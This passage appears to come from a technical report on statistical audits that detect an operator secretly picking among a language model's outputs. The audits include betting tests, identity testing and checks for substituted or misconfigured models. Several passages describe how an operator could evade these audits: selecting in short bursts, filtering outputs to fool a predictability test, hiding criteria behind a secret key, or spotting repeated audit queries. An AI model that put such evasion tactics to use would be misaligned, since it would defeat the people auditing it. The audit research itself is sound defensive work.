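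Assuming that the operator selects on every order is even riskier. If the auditor bets that the operator picks the best of ten candidates, a single quote at rank 0.1 multiplies the bet by one hundred-millionth, and such quotes are common when the operator selects on only 1% of orders. The auditor should instead multiply by the mixture density 1 − ε + ε·n·u^(n−1), where ε is the assumed fraction of orders with selection. This factor never falls below 1 − ε, so one low quote reduces the bet by at most a fraction ε.

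An auditor who doesn't know n or ε can split the initial dollar across several guesses. Four values of n (2, 4, 10 and 100) and three of ε (1%, 10% and 100%) make 12 combinations. The auditor bets a twelfth of a dollar on each, keeps a separate running product for each, and accuses when the total reaches $100. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the false-alarm guarantee holds.

In the worst case, the best of the 12 bets has to grow 1,200-fold instead of 100-fold, which requires an extra ln 12, or 2.5 nats. If the operator always selects, the average wait rises from 24 to 37 quotes with two candidates, and from about 3 to 5 with ten. If it selects from ten candidates on only 1% of orders, the wait rises from about 22,000 to 34,000 quotes. A true n between two values on the list adds little to the loss. For example, betting on four against an operator with six candidates still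 gains 0.89 of the possible 0.96 nats per quote.

The auditor can also learn what to bet on from earlier outputs. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this approach to check whether a deployed model still behaved like the one that had passed its tests. They gave both models the same prompts, scored each answer for a behaviour such as toxicity, and trained a small neural network on past scores to choose the next bet. An adjustable tolerance reduces each payoff slightly, so unimportant changes don't set off the alarm.

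Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each. For Llama 3, their test caught even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5%. A change of model that greatly improved translation showed up in nearly every run after 100 samples. They warn that the test is not designed for highly isolated changes, which may not appear in general testing. An operator that selects on only a few chosen orders creates much the same problem.

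*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses betting to check whether a provider overstates the number of tokens it charges for. After each reply, the auditor multiplies the running evidence by 1 + λE, where E is the reported length minus an estimate of what an honest provider would report, and λ sets the size of the bet.

### When selection starts midway

An operator might behave honestly for months and start selecting only after the first audit. An e-process running since the start will have lost almost all its value by then. A one-dollar bet on two candidates loses 0.31 nats per honest quote, so after 100 honest orders it is typically worth less than a trillionth of a dollar. The bet would then need about 160 orders with selection to return to one dollar.

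The remedy is to start a new bet at every order. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the auditor adds a fresh dollar before each quote and tracks the total M:

new M = (1 + old M) × likelihood ratio of the latest quote

Past losses no longer matter, because at least one dollar is always in play. But because new money keeps coming in, an alarm threshold of 1/α now guarantees only that a false alarm takes at least 1/α orders to arrive on average. A threshold of 100 could therefore allow a false alarm every 100 orders on average. A hospital that places 10,000 orders a year and wants at most one false alarm per decade on average needs a threshold of 100,000.

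In their work on adaptive audits, Zhou and colleagues keep the stricter guarantee by dividing a single dollar among all possible starting points. For example, the auditor could reserve 1/(j(j+1)) of the dollar for a bet that starts at order j, since these shares add up to 1. The chance of ever accusing an honest operator then stays below α, but bets that start later get less money. If selection starts at order 1,000, the bet starting there begins with about a millionth of a dollar.

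The table shows roughly how many selected orders pass before an alarm if the operator selects on every order once it begins. The 12-way split is for an auditor who doesn't know n, and the other columns are for one who does.

| Candidates n | One bet from the start, α = 1% | 12-way split, α = 1% | New dollar each order, threshold 100,000 | Divided dollar, selection from order 1,000, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
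| 2 | 24 | 37 | 60 | 95 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Zhou and colleagues used restarts because their auditor needs time to learn where a system fails. In a partly simulated test with science questions, an automated auditor looked for subjects in which a model did badly. The auditor did best when it both restarted its bets and estimated the failure rate from past answers. When it bet on a fixed failure rate, restarts made little difference. An auditor given the weak subject in advance could reach a conclusion after 15 to 25 answers.

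*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure when the original distribution is unknown, estimating it from a small sample collected beforehand. The guarantee is exact only in the limit as that sample grows, but 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments. The monitor bets that any difference it finds between earlier and later texts will continue.

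They tested the monitor on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One of them also identified that clinicians had to reorganise the notes or cut unnecessary content less often after the update. The hospital's auditor has an easier task, because the reference model supplies as many honest quotes as needed for each order.

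Even with restarts, an operator can avoid the alarm by selecting in short bursts. With ten candidates, each quote can raise the evidence at most tenfold, so a burst of four selected orders will almost never reach a threshold of 100,000. If the operator then waits for honest quotes to bring the evidence back down, the auditor again has to detect occasional selection among a very large number of orders.

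## Testing when the criterion is unknown

An auditor who doesn't know what the operator selects for can usually list some plausible criteria. The purchasing agent's operator might favour high prices, long letters, a cheerful tone or any one of several hundred suppliers. Testing a long list of criteria takes only a few more outputs than testing one, but testing for every conceivable criterion at once can take more outputs than the hospital will ever receive.

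### A list of suspected criteria

Suppose the list has J criteria. The auditor already generates about 100 reference letters per order for the rank test on price, and can score the same letters on length, tone and the other criteria. Each criterion then has its own ranks and its own total T, the sum of −ln u. The auditor accuses the operator if any of the J totals is too low.

If the operator is honest, 1,000 separate tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, J, so each test here runs at 0.005%. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the criteria overlap, as price and length might.

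Correcting for J criteria takes few extra outputs, because making false alarms J times rarer requires only about ln J more nats of evidence. For 1,000 criteria that is 6.9 nats. An operator that releases the best of ten provides 1.40 nats per output, which suggests about five more outputs. The exact figure, from the chi-squared distribution, is six. The table gives the number of outputs needed for 95% power with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

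| Candidates n | 1 criterion | 10 criteria | 100 criteria | 1,000 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 40 | 56 | 71 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With ten candidates and 1,000 criteria, the auditor accuses if the total for any criterion over nine outputs is below 1.62. With a million criteria, the auditor would need only 14 outputs.

The number of orders needed to detect a yes-or-no criterion grows in roughly the same proportion, but it starts higher. Detecting that an operator with ten candidates favours supplier A took about 630 orders when that was the only criterion suspected. If it is one of 1,000 criteria, detection takes about 1,450 orders, and the auditor accuses the operator when nine letters name A.

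An operator might select for short letters instead of long ones, so each direction counts as a separate criterion. The auditor can also divide the 5% false-alarm rate unequally among the criteria. If the operator earns a commission on price, it makes sense to assign half of the 5% to price and split the rest among the less likely criteria.

These figures assume that the true criterion is on the list. Testing a close substitute also works, but takes more data. Suppose the operator picks the best of ten outputs by its own expected profit, which has a correlation of 0.5 with price. If both follow normal distributions, selection raises the average price by 0.77 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the operator selected on price itself. A test of the average price then needs about 17 orders instead of three.

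### Why the list comes before the data

The Bonferroni correction works only if the auditor knows J, and an auditor who picks a criterion after reading the letters does not know it. Suppose half of the model's letters mention delivery times, and the auditor reads nine honest letters and notices that all nine do. The chance of that is one in 512. But if the auditor would have noticed any of 1,000 independent features, each present in half of the model's letters, the chance that at least one appears in all nine is 86%.

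Taken to the extreme, this approach can implicate any operator. For any set of released letters, some ranking puts exactly those letters at the top, and by that ranking the operator always released the best candidate. The auditor should therefore write down the criteria, scoring rules and thresholds before seeing any outputs, and ideally leave a dated copy with a third party. Each entry should name the exact program that computes the score, because an entry like "tone" would let the auditor choose among many ways of scoring it afterwards.

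An auditor who guesses a criterion from reading the letters can still test it on later ones. If the first 20 orders suggest that the operator favours letters that mention delivery times, the auditor can fix that single criterion and start a new test at order 21. The first 20 orders don't count as evidence for it. Richter and colleagues' betting test applies the same principle after every output.

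A betting auditor can split the starting dollar among the criteria, just as it can among guesses about n. Splitting it equally among 1,000 criteria again reduces the evidence by 6.9 nats. The auditor can also set aside part of the dollar for criteria that come up later, as long as each new bet begins with the next order.

### With no list at all

Computer scientists call the general problem identity testing. The tester knows one distribution over k possible outcomes and sees samples from another. It has to decide whether the two are identical or at least a total variation distance ε apart. (Here ε is a distance, not the share of orders on which the operator selects.) In the worst case, this takes a number of samples on the order of

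√k / ε²

*A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) gives a short proof that this many samples are enough. No test works with fewer, up to a constant factor.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Among 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, samples from k equally likely outcomes start to repeat after about √k draws. Until then, a tester who doesn't know which outcomes the operator favours has no evidence of selection.

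*Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) cites a standard example in which the unknown distribution is either uniform over all k outcomes or uniform over a random half of them. Any single sample looks the same in both cases. Repeats are twice as common in the second case, but the tester needs about √k samples to see any.

The same argument applies to an operator that picks the better of two candidates according to an arbitrary hidden ranking. The total variation distance ε is 1/4, so √k/ε² is 16√k. If an order has k = 1 trillion equally likely answers, the auditor needs 16 million outputs, up to a constant factor, compared with 23 when the auditor knows the ranking.

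Counting repeats gives almost the same figure. Two answers match with probability 1/k under honest sampling and 4/(3k) under selection, because the average squared likelihood ratio is 4/3. The auditor expects about 113 matching pairs among 15 million honest answers and about 150 among 15 million selected ones. This difference is just large enough to separate the two with 5% false alarms and 95% power. If the operator picks from ten candidates, matches are more than five times as common as under honest sampling, but the auditor still needs nearly two million answers.

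Every test needs repeated answers. If the hidden ranking is equally likely to be any ordering of the answers, then every set of different answers is as likely as any other, just as under honest sampling, so only repeats can provide evidence of selection.

All of these answers must also be for the same order, but the hospital gets only one answer per order. If the operator used a new arbitrary ranking for each order, the released letters would have exactly the honest distribution, and no number of orders would reveal the selection. The tests in earlier sections work because an operator with a real motive, such as a commission, favours the same kind of answer on every order.

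Demanding more certainty adds relatively little to the cost. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, prove that if δ is the permitted chance of either error, the required number of samples is on the order of

(√(k·ln(1/δ)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

When k is large, lowering δ from 5% to one in a million therefore only about doubles the number of samples needed. The older method of repeating a test and taking a majority vote would multiply it by between four and five. When honest sampling makes all outcomes equally likely, the test by Diakonikolas and colleagues measures how far the observed frequencies are from equal. They show that this works even with fewer samples than outcomes. Researchers had assumed it couldn't, because the observed frequencies are then far from equal even under honest sampling. But they are still measurably closer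 to equal than under a distribution that differs from the honest one by ε.

### Unequal probabilities

A real model doesn't give all its answers the same probability. When the known probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, Diakonikolas and Kane replace √k with

(q₁^(2/3) + q₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2)

up to logarithmic factors. With k equal probabilities, this is √k again.

How much this helps depends on how much of the probability is on rare answers. Suppose half is on ten stock replies and the other half is spread evenly over a trillion letters. The expression is then about 500,000, compared with a million when all trillion letters are equally likely, so the auditor saves only half the work.

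A test can also ignore rare outcomes if their total probability is well below ε. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) gives a more detailed bound that reflects this. If the trillion letters together make up only 1% of answers, the test can focus on the ten stock replies, and the requirement falls to around 50 samples, up to a constant factor. Identity testing can therefore work for short factual answers, even when the criterion is unknown. Free-form letters are closer to the first case, or worse.

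Research on strings confirms how quickly the cost grows with length. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, study distributions over strings of any length. Their test finds a cut-off length that the known distribution rarely exceeds, discards longer samples and applies a standard test to the rest. It takes on the order of

√k/ε² + k/log k

samples, where k is roughly the number of possible strings up to the cut-off. The second term arises because their test also has to accept distributions that differ slightly from the known one.

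Because k grows exponentially with the cut-off length, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method is practical only for small alphabets and distributions in which long strings are very rare. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token answers, and the second term alone comes to tens of trillions of samples. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) applies this kind of test to the verification of language models, but its complexity is still exponential in the cut-off length.

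### Next-token probabilities

Knowing the honest next-token probabilities doesn't avoid the √k sample requirement, because the identity-testing bound already assumes the tester knows the honest distribution completely. Having the same information about the distribution of released letters would help.

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, show how large the difference would be. They estimate the distance between two distributions over texts of L tokens when the tester can choose any opening and learn how each distribution continues it. If the tester sees exact next-token probabilities, the cost is on the order of L/ε² queries, where ε is now the permitted error. The method is simple:

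1. Draw texts from the first distribution.
2. Compute each text's probability under both distributions from the next-token probabilities.
3. Subtract the ratio of the second probability to the first from 1, and replace negative results with 0.
4. Average the results over all the texts.

The average estimates the total variation distance. About 120 letters are enough to get within 1/8 of it with 95% confidence, however many letters are possible. If the tester can only sample the next token after a chosen opening, the requirement rises to about L²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next. In a synthetic test, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact probabilities to reach the same accuracy. *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (2024) gives a query count roughly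 proportional to length for deciding only whether two distributions are the same.

This kind of access is hard to get when the operator selects among complete letters. The operator's server computes the next-token probabilities of the unaltered, honest model. It never computes the probabilities after selection, which depend on how every possible completed letter would rank. The auditor could ask the operator to continue a half-written letter, but the operator would then select among continuations of that opening, which generally gives a different distribution from selecting among complete letters. The operator could also recognise such unusual requests and answer them honestly.

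### Two tests for substituted models

Practical tests avoid the √k scaling by using a few features of the text instead of its exact wording. Two of the best-developed tests check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect several answers to each prompt from the provider and several from the reference model. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their tokens match. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the distributions differ. This test is a form of maximum mean discrepancy.

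They also tried counting only exact matches, but small samples may contain no duplicates, which is the birthday problem again. Comparing tokens position by position gives partial credit to answers that are similar but not identical. Of the tests they compared, this one lost the least power as they lengthened answers from one token to 50.

The main experiment used 25 prompts at a time, each an instruction to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were watermarked or ran at reduced numerical precision. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

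Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost at most a dollar. The answers from one flagged endpoint, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, appeared less varied than the reference model's. Selection can make answers less varied, but so can a lower temperature, and the test can detect a difference between two distributions but not its cause. Nothing in the study suggests that any of these companies was selecting outputs.

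The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. They used 100 prompts from real conversations, with 100 reference answers for each. They score an answer by ranking each token among the reference model's possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and averaging the logarithms of the ranks. Predictable text has a low score. This score separated the models better than four alternatives, including the probability of the whole text.

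They rank the provider's answer among the reference answers and use the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test adds up the squared gaps between the sorted ranks and evenly spaced values, so it can detect a shift in either direction or clustering in the middle.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that substituted another model on a varying share of requests, and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. Both tests used 100 answers from the provider, and the Gao test drew them from ten prompts with ten answers each.

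| Substitution | Average power, rank-based uniformity test | Average power, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4-bit precision | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4-bit precision | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4-bit precision | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8-bit precision | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt (three prompts) | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |

The power to detect the 8-bit version of Gemma was 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. The comparison of tokens by position was also sensitive to formatting. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, and the Gao test flagged it every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the provider 21% of the time.

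Price and colleagues note that the Gao test has no theoretical guarantee of detecting a given difference, and that the analysis of the rank-based test depends on assumptions about how the scores behave. *API-TAIL* also scores one answer per prompt, but first adjusts for temperature.

### What these tests could reveal about selection

Neither research team tested its method on best-of-n selection, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

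The rank-based uniformity test should detect an operator that selects for predictable text, because its score measures almost exactly that. By a rough calculation, it would need about 40 outputs to detect selection of the better of two candidates, compared with 23 for the summed rank test, which is one-sided. The 100 prompts that Zhu and colleagues used would be more than enough.

With any other criterion, detection depends on how strongly the criterion correlates with predictability. Suppose expensive quotes tend to use slightly less predictable wording, with a correlation of 0.3. If both scores follow normal distributions, a test on 100 outputs would almost always detect an operator that picks the most expensive of ten quotes, but would detect one that picks the more expensive of two only about a third of the time. If price and predictability are independent, the ranks stay uniform and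 the test can't detect the selection, no matter how many candidates the operator draws.

A preference for supplier A would be especially hard to detect. If A's name is the 50th most likely token at the point where the supplier appears, it adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the sum of logarithms, which changes the average over a 400-token letter by only 0.01. With ten candidates per order, only 1% of the released letters name A at all. Counting how often the letters name A is far more effective, but the auditor has to suspect A already.

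The Gao test should detect selection that changes which tokens appear at particular positions, such as a preference for one of two common suppliers whose names come early in the letter. It should also detect a preference for short answers, because it fills the missing positions with a special token. But it compares only answers to the same prompt, so the hospital would have to submit each order several times. Zhu and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can spot repeated queries and treat them differently.

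Both teams also cut answers off early, at 30 tokens in the rank-based tests and at 50 or 250 in the Gao tests. If the price appears after the cut-off, the test can detect selection on price only through differences in the earlier text. An auditor should therefore use complete letters.

An operator who knows the test can also work around it. Zhu and colleagues say they have not tried their method against a fully informed adversary. With ten candidates, an operator could discard the letters with unusual predictability scores and choose the most expensive of the rest. An auditor can respond by continuing to test for price, since the operator can't earn a higher commission without raising it.

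The auditor could instead train a classifier to tell released letters from reference letters, then use its score as a single fixed criterion on later orders. This might uncover a criterion nobody had thought of. But it would probably need many outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that an existing classifier method for identifying models took too many queries to be practical.

### Criteria hidden by a secret key

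Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a selection criterion that depends on a secret key can make the released outputs indistinguishable from honest ones to any efficient test. A key alone doesn't guarantee this, since the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected a watermark whose pattern depends on a key. A key also can't hide a rise in prices or in recommendations of supplier A, because the auditor can measure those without it. If the operator's purpose has no measurable effect of this kind, the auditor has to prevent selection rather than detect it, for example by fixing the random seeds in advance.

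## When the honest distribution is only roughly known

An honest operator can fail any of these tests if the auditor's reference differs slightly from the system the operator really runs.

### How honest settings imitate selection

A small change in temperature can look like selection for a rare outcome. Suppose one token decides between supplier A and the usual supplier, and A has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at a temperature of 1.0. Raising the temperature to 1.1 increases that to 1.9 in 1,000, almost as much as if the operator had picked from two candidates.

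Other settings also shift the outputs. A top-p or top-k cut-off can remove A altogether and make every remaining token slightly more likely. A repetition penalty makes words the model has already used less likely, which affects any letter that names the same supplier twice. A default system prompt, which the operator adds to every order, can change tone, length and choice of supplier at once. Reduced numerical precision changes every probability a little, usually in no particular direction. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), companies that host the same open-weight model also differ in their context windows and safety wrappers.

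Operators may not know about some of these settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models with the same prompts and settings on five inference engines, the programs that execute a model, and compared the results with those from a standard implementation. One engine, Ollama, applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default and added a start token to the prompt even when configured to leave the prompt unchanged. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 62% of a set of school mathematics problems on Ollama and 78% on the standard implementation. On a set of science questions, its answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama. An auditor testing for selection of short answers would have wrongly accused an operator who was only running the model on Ollama.

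Model developers run into this problem too. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores and traced a significant portion of them to misused sampling settings. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says it responded by enforcing temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service. It then found widespread differences between its service and those of other companies.

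### Why more outputs don't help

Collecting more outputs makes a wrong reference more likely to cause a false alarm, because the test eventually detects the mismatch. Suppose an undeclared setting raises the average rank of honest quotes from 0.50 to 0.51. The average rank under best-of-n is n/(n+1), so 0.51 corresponds to n = 1.04, although n must be a whole number in real selection. If the whole distribution of ranks matches that value of n, the average of −ln u is 0.96 instead of 1, and the rank test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% behaves as follows.

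| Orders examined | Chance of accusing the honest operator |
|---|---|
| 23 | 7% |
| 92 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The false-alarm rate doubles at 92 orders, and an accusation is almost certain after a year's orders. With stricter thresholds, the rate grows proportionally faster. For example, a rate of one in a million doubles after about 25 orders.

Real audits show errors of this size. Zhu and colleagues used their rank-based uniformity test to compare the same Llama model on two types of graphics card. With 100 outputs per trial, the test detected a difference in 9.4% of trials instead of the expected 5%. For two other models, the figure was about 6%.

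Mismatches do the most harm to tests for occasional selection. An operator that picks from ten candidates on 1% of orders raises the average rank by only 0.004, less than half the shift in the example. Detecting that rise took 25,000 quotes with a perfect reference. If the reference is off by 0.01, an accusation based on that many quotes would rest on very weak evidence of selection.

### Testing against a set of honest distributions

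The auditor can allow for uncertainty by testing against a composite null, a set of distributions that all count as honest. The auditor lists the configurations an honest operator might use, finds the 5% threshold for each, and accuses the operator only if the result is beyond every threshold. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every configuration on the list, however many outputs the auditor examines.

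For the rank test on price, this tolerance can add few orders to the number needed for detection. If the worst honest configuration behaves like selection from 1.1 candidates, the auditor divides the usual threshold for T, the sum of −ln u, by 1.1. Catching an operator that picks from two candidates on every order then takes 31 orders instead of 23, while catching one that picks from four or ten candidates still takes seven or three orders, respectively. But even with unlimited data, the test can no longer detect selection that moves the ranks no further than the worst honest configuration does.

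An auditor who checks after every order can keep a separate running product of likelihood ratios against each honest configuration and accuse only when the smallest product reaches 1/α. Averaging the products, as the auditor did when n was unknown, would not be safe here, because strong evidence against an unused configuration could outweigh the lack of evidence against the one in use.

Tolerance is far more expensive when the criterion is unknown. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* considers a tester that must accept any distribution within a distance ε₁ of the reference and reject any that is at least ε₂ away. With k possible outcomes, the required number of samples is on the order of

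√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

up to a logarithmic factor. In the earlier example with a trillion equally likely letters and selection from two candidates, an exact reference required about 16 million samples. If the tester must tolerate mismatches half as large as the selection effect, the formula gives about 145 billion. Only a mismatch of around one part in a million costs nothing extra.

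### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, builds a composite null into a practical test for substituted models. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model and one response per prompt from the provider. The test has four steps:

1. Score each response by its standardised surprisal. A token's surprisal is −ln of its probability. The auditor adds up the surprisal of all tokens, subtracts the total the model would produce on average at those positions, and divides by the standard deviation. A letter with 230 nats of surprisal, where 200 is typical and the standard deviation is 10, scores 3.
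2. Fit one temperature to the whole batch. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores add up closest to zero.
3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a threshold set by the worst honest configuration. The auditor generates responses under 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, cut-offs, penalties, precisions and system prompts, simulates 2,000 honest audits of each, and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles.

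The second step works because honest settings tend to shift all responses together, while a substitute model adds a few responses that are improbable at any temperature. Without the fitted temperature, the threshold has to allow for every honest temperature, and power fell to zero in three of the four test settings. With the fitted temperature, the thresholds were only five to eight outliers in 200 responses.

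*API-TAIL* reports false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints, with 200 requests per audit. Each endpoint is a company's service for one of two models. The table shows the audit's power when the provider secretly answers 10% of the 200 requests with another model. Short responses had at most 30 tokens and were sampled at a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

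| Advertised model | Substitute | Power, short responses | Power, long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
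| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The test missed the previous Qwen release when it came from the developer's own platform with default settings. With 400 requests, a quarter of them substituted, the power was only 0.07. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so detection depended on how the substitute was served as well as on the model itself.

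Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test had zero power against 10% substitution on short responses when their thresholds also had to cover every honest configuration. The original tests' earlier successes relied on a reference with known settings.

The guarantee covers only configurations that resemble those on the list. The researchers had found that the Qwen developer's own endpoint penalizes repeated words. When they removed the five configurations with penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for that endpoint rose from 3.5% to 27% on short responses. The 26 endpoints exclude ten with unusual settings, such as 4-bit precision. One of those ten openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

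### Why a test for improbable outputs misses selection

*API-TAIL* counts improbable responses, and selection among genuine samples makes these at most n times as common. Even an operator that always released the most surprising of ten letters would be unlikely to trigger the alarm. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of honest letters score above 3. Selection raises this to at most 1.3%, an average of 2.7 letters in 200, and the alarm thresholds were five to eight.

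Fitting the temperature makes selection even harder to detect. If an operator releases the most predictable of several letters, all the scores drop together, and the auditor would attribute the drop to a lower temperature. A test for selection should therefore measure the suspected criterion directly and use the list of honest configurations only to set the threshold.

### When refusals look like selection

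A refusal filter removes some outputs, and those that remain may be unrepresentative, depending on whether the filter screens the prompt or the answer.

If the filter reads only the prompt, the letters it lets through are still honest draws for their orders, so ranks computed order by order stay uniform. But counts pooled over many orders can mislead. Suppose medical devices make up a quarter of orders, and the agent names supplier A in one of every 250 letters about them and in no others. A's overall rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the filter refuses two thirds of the other orders, devices make up half of what is left and A's rate doubles, as it would if the operator had picked from two candidates.

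A filter that blocks answers based on their content also selects among them, whatever its purpose. If it blocks the cheapest fifth of letters because they tend to offer unlicensed goods, the average of −ln u falls to 0.60, and the auditor would estimate that the operator picks from about 1.7 candidates. The auditor can correct for this by running the reference letters through the same filter.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, November 2026) shows how hard the two cases can be to separate. Desyatirikov tested from the outside whether Claude Fable 5.1 carries a watermark, as its developer Anthropic says it does. Such a watermark uses secret keys to bias each word choice according to the tokens just before it. Desyatirikov asked the model to copy a sentence containing a 40-digit number and complete it with one of four fruits. The number had nine versions, which differed only in the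 last digit. With a watermark, each last digit should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction however the sentence begins.

The model chose kiwis about 70% of the time after a 1 or a 2, but only 19% to 24% of the time after a 3, 5 or 6. The main test rejected the hypothesis that the digit had no effect on the model's choices. However, a safety filter had refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. If the filter had blocked kiwi answers more often after some digits, it could have created the pattern without any watermark. Desyatirikov's plan, written before the data came in, required that refusals not cluster by digit, so the official verdict was "inconclusive".

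Later evidence makes the filter a less likely explanation. When the prompt contained the same number without spaces between the digits, the filter refused none of 2,304 requests, although the answers had the same form. This suggests that it was reacting to the prompt. By November, Anthropic also listed the older Claude Sonnet 5 as watermarked. Desyatirikov repeated the September test on it with identical prompts, and a pattern closely matching Fable's had appeared, with no refusals. Haiku 4.5, another newly watermarked model, still showed no such pattern. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation but left the original verdict unchanged.

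The audit also shows why it is useful to compare a model with its own earlier outputs. An unwatermarked Qwen model showed a digit effect as large as Fable's, so the size of the effect alone could not establish its cause. The change in Sonnet 5's outputs between September and November was much stronger evidence.

### Declared selection as the baseline

When an honest operator declares that it selects among outputs, the declared procedure becomes the baseline. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting called best_of, with a default of 1, which generates several completions on the server and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. Red Hat's *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling* describes a library that adds a similar step to any model with a compatible interface, without changing the model's weights.

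Suppose the operator declares that it releases the highest of four quotes but draws eight. Under the declared procedure, a rank u falls below t with probability t⁴, so u⁴ is uniform between 0 and 1. With eight candidates, u⁴ falls below t with probability t², as an ordinary rank does when the operator picks the higher of two. The auditor therefore needs 23 orders, the same number needed to tell two candidates from one, and accuses if T is below 15.72/4, or 3.93.

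Only the ratio of actual to declared candidates matters, so four extra candidates are much harder to detect when the declared number is larger. If the operator declares 16 and uses 20, the ratio is 1.25 and detection takes about 220 orders. With a yes-or-no criterion, though, the same ratio is easier to detect when the declared number is larger, because the outcome appears more often. Telling eight candidates from four by counting letters that name supplier A takes about 3,900 orders, compared with 15,700 for telling two from one.

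The operator may declare one criterion and secretly use another. If it says it picks the most helpful of four letters, the auditor can run that whole procedure about 100 times for each order, using the declared scoring program, and rank the released price among the results. For 23 orders this takes 9,200 letters instead of 2,300, because each run generates four. If the released prices still tend to rank high, the declared selection can't be the cause.

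### Fixing the reference before the audit

The auditor and operator should settle the following before the auditor sees any outputs:

- The exact model file, its numerical precision, the hardware, and the inference engine with its version number. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting all of these, along with how the software formats prompts and which optimisations it uses.
- The full text sent to the model, including any system prompt and start tokens.
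- The temperature, top-p, top-k, length limit and every penalty, written out even where the operator uses the default. Kimi's *benchmark best practice* publishes such defaults for one model, including n = 1.
- A check that the service enforces these settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* sends requests with forbidden values and confirms that the service rejects them. An operator could pass this check and still draw extra candidates privately, because the check covers only what customers may ask for.
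- The declared number of candidates, the program that ranks them, and every point at which the system may try again. Automatic retries after a badly formatted answer are also a form of selection.
- What each refusal filter reads, what happens after a refusal, and how uneven refusals must be before the audit counts as inconclusive. The operator should log every refusal.
- The list of honest configurations, the threshold that covers all of them, and the weakest selection the test can still detect with that threshold.
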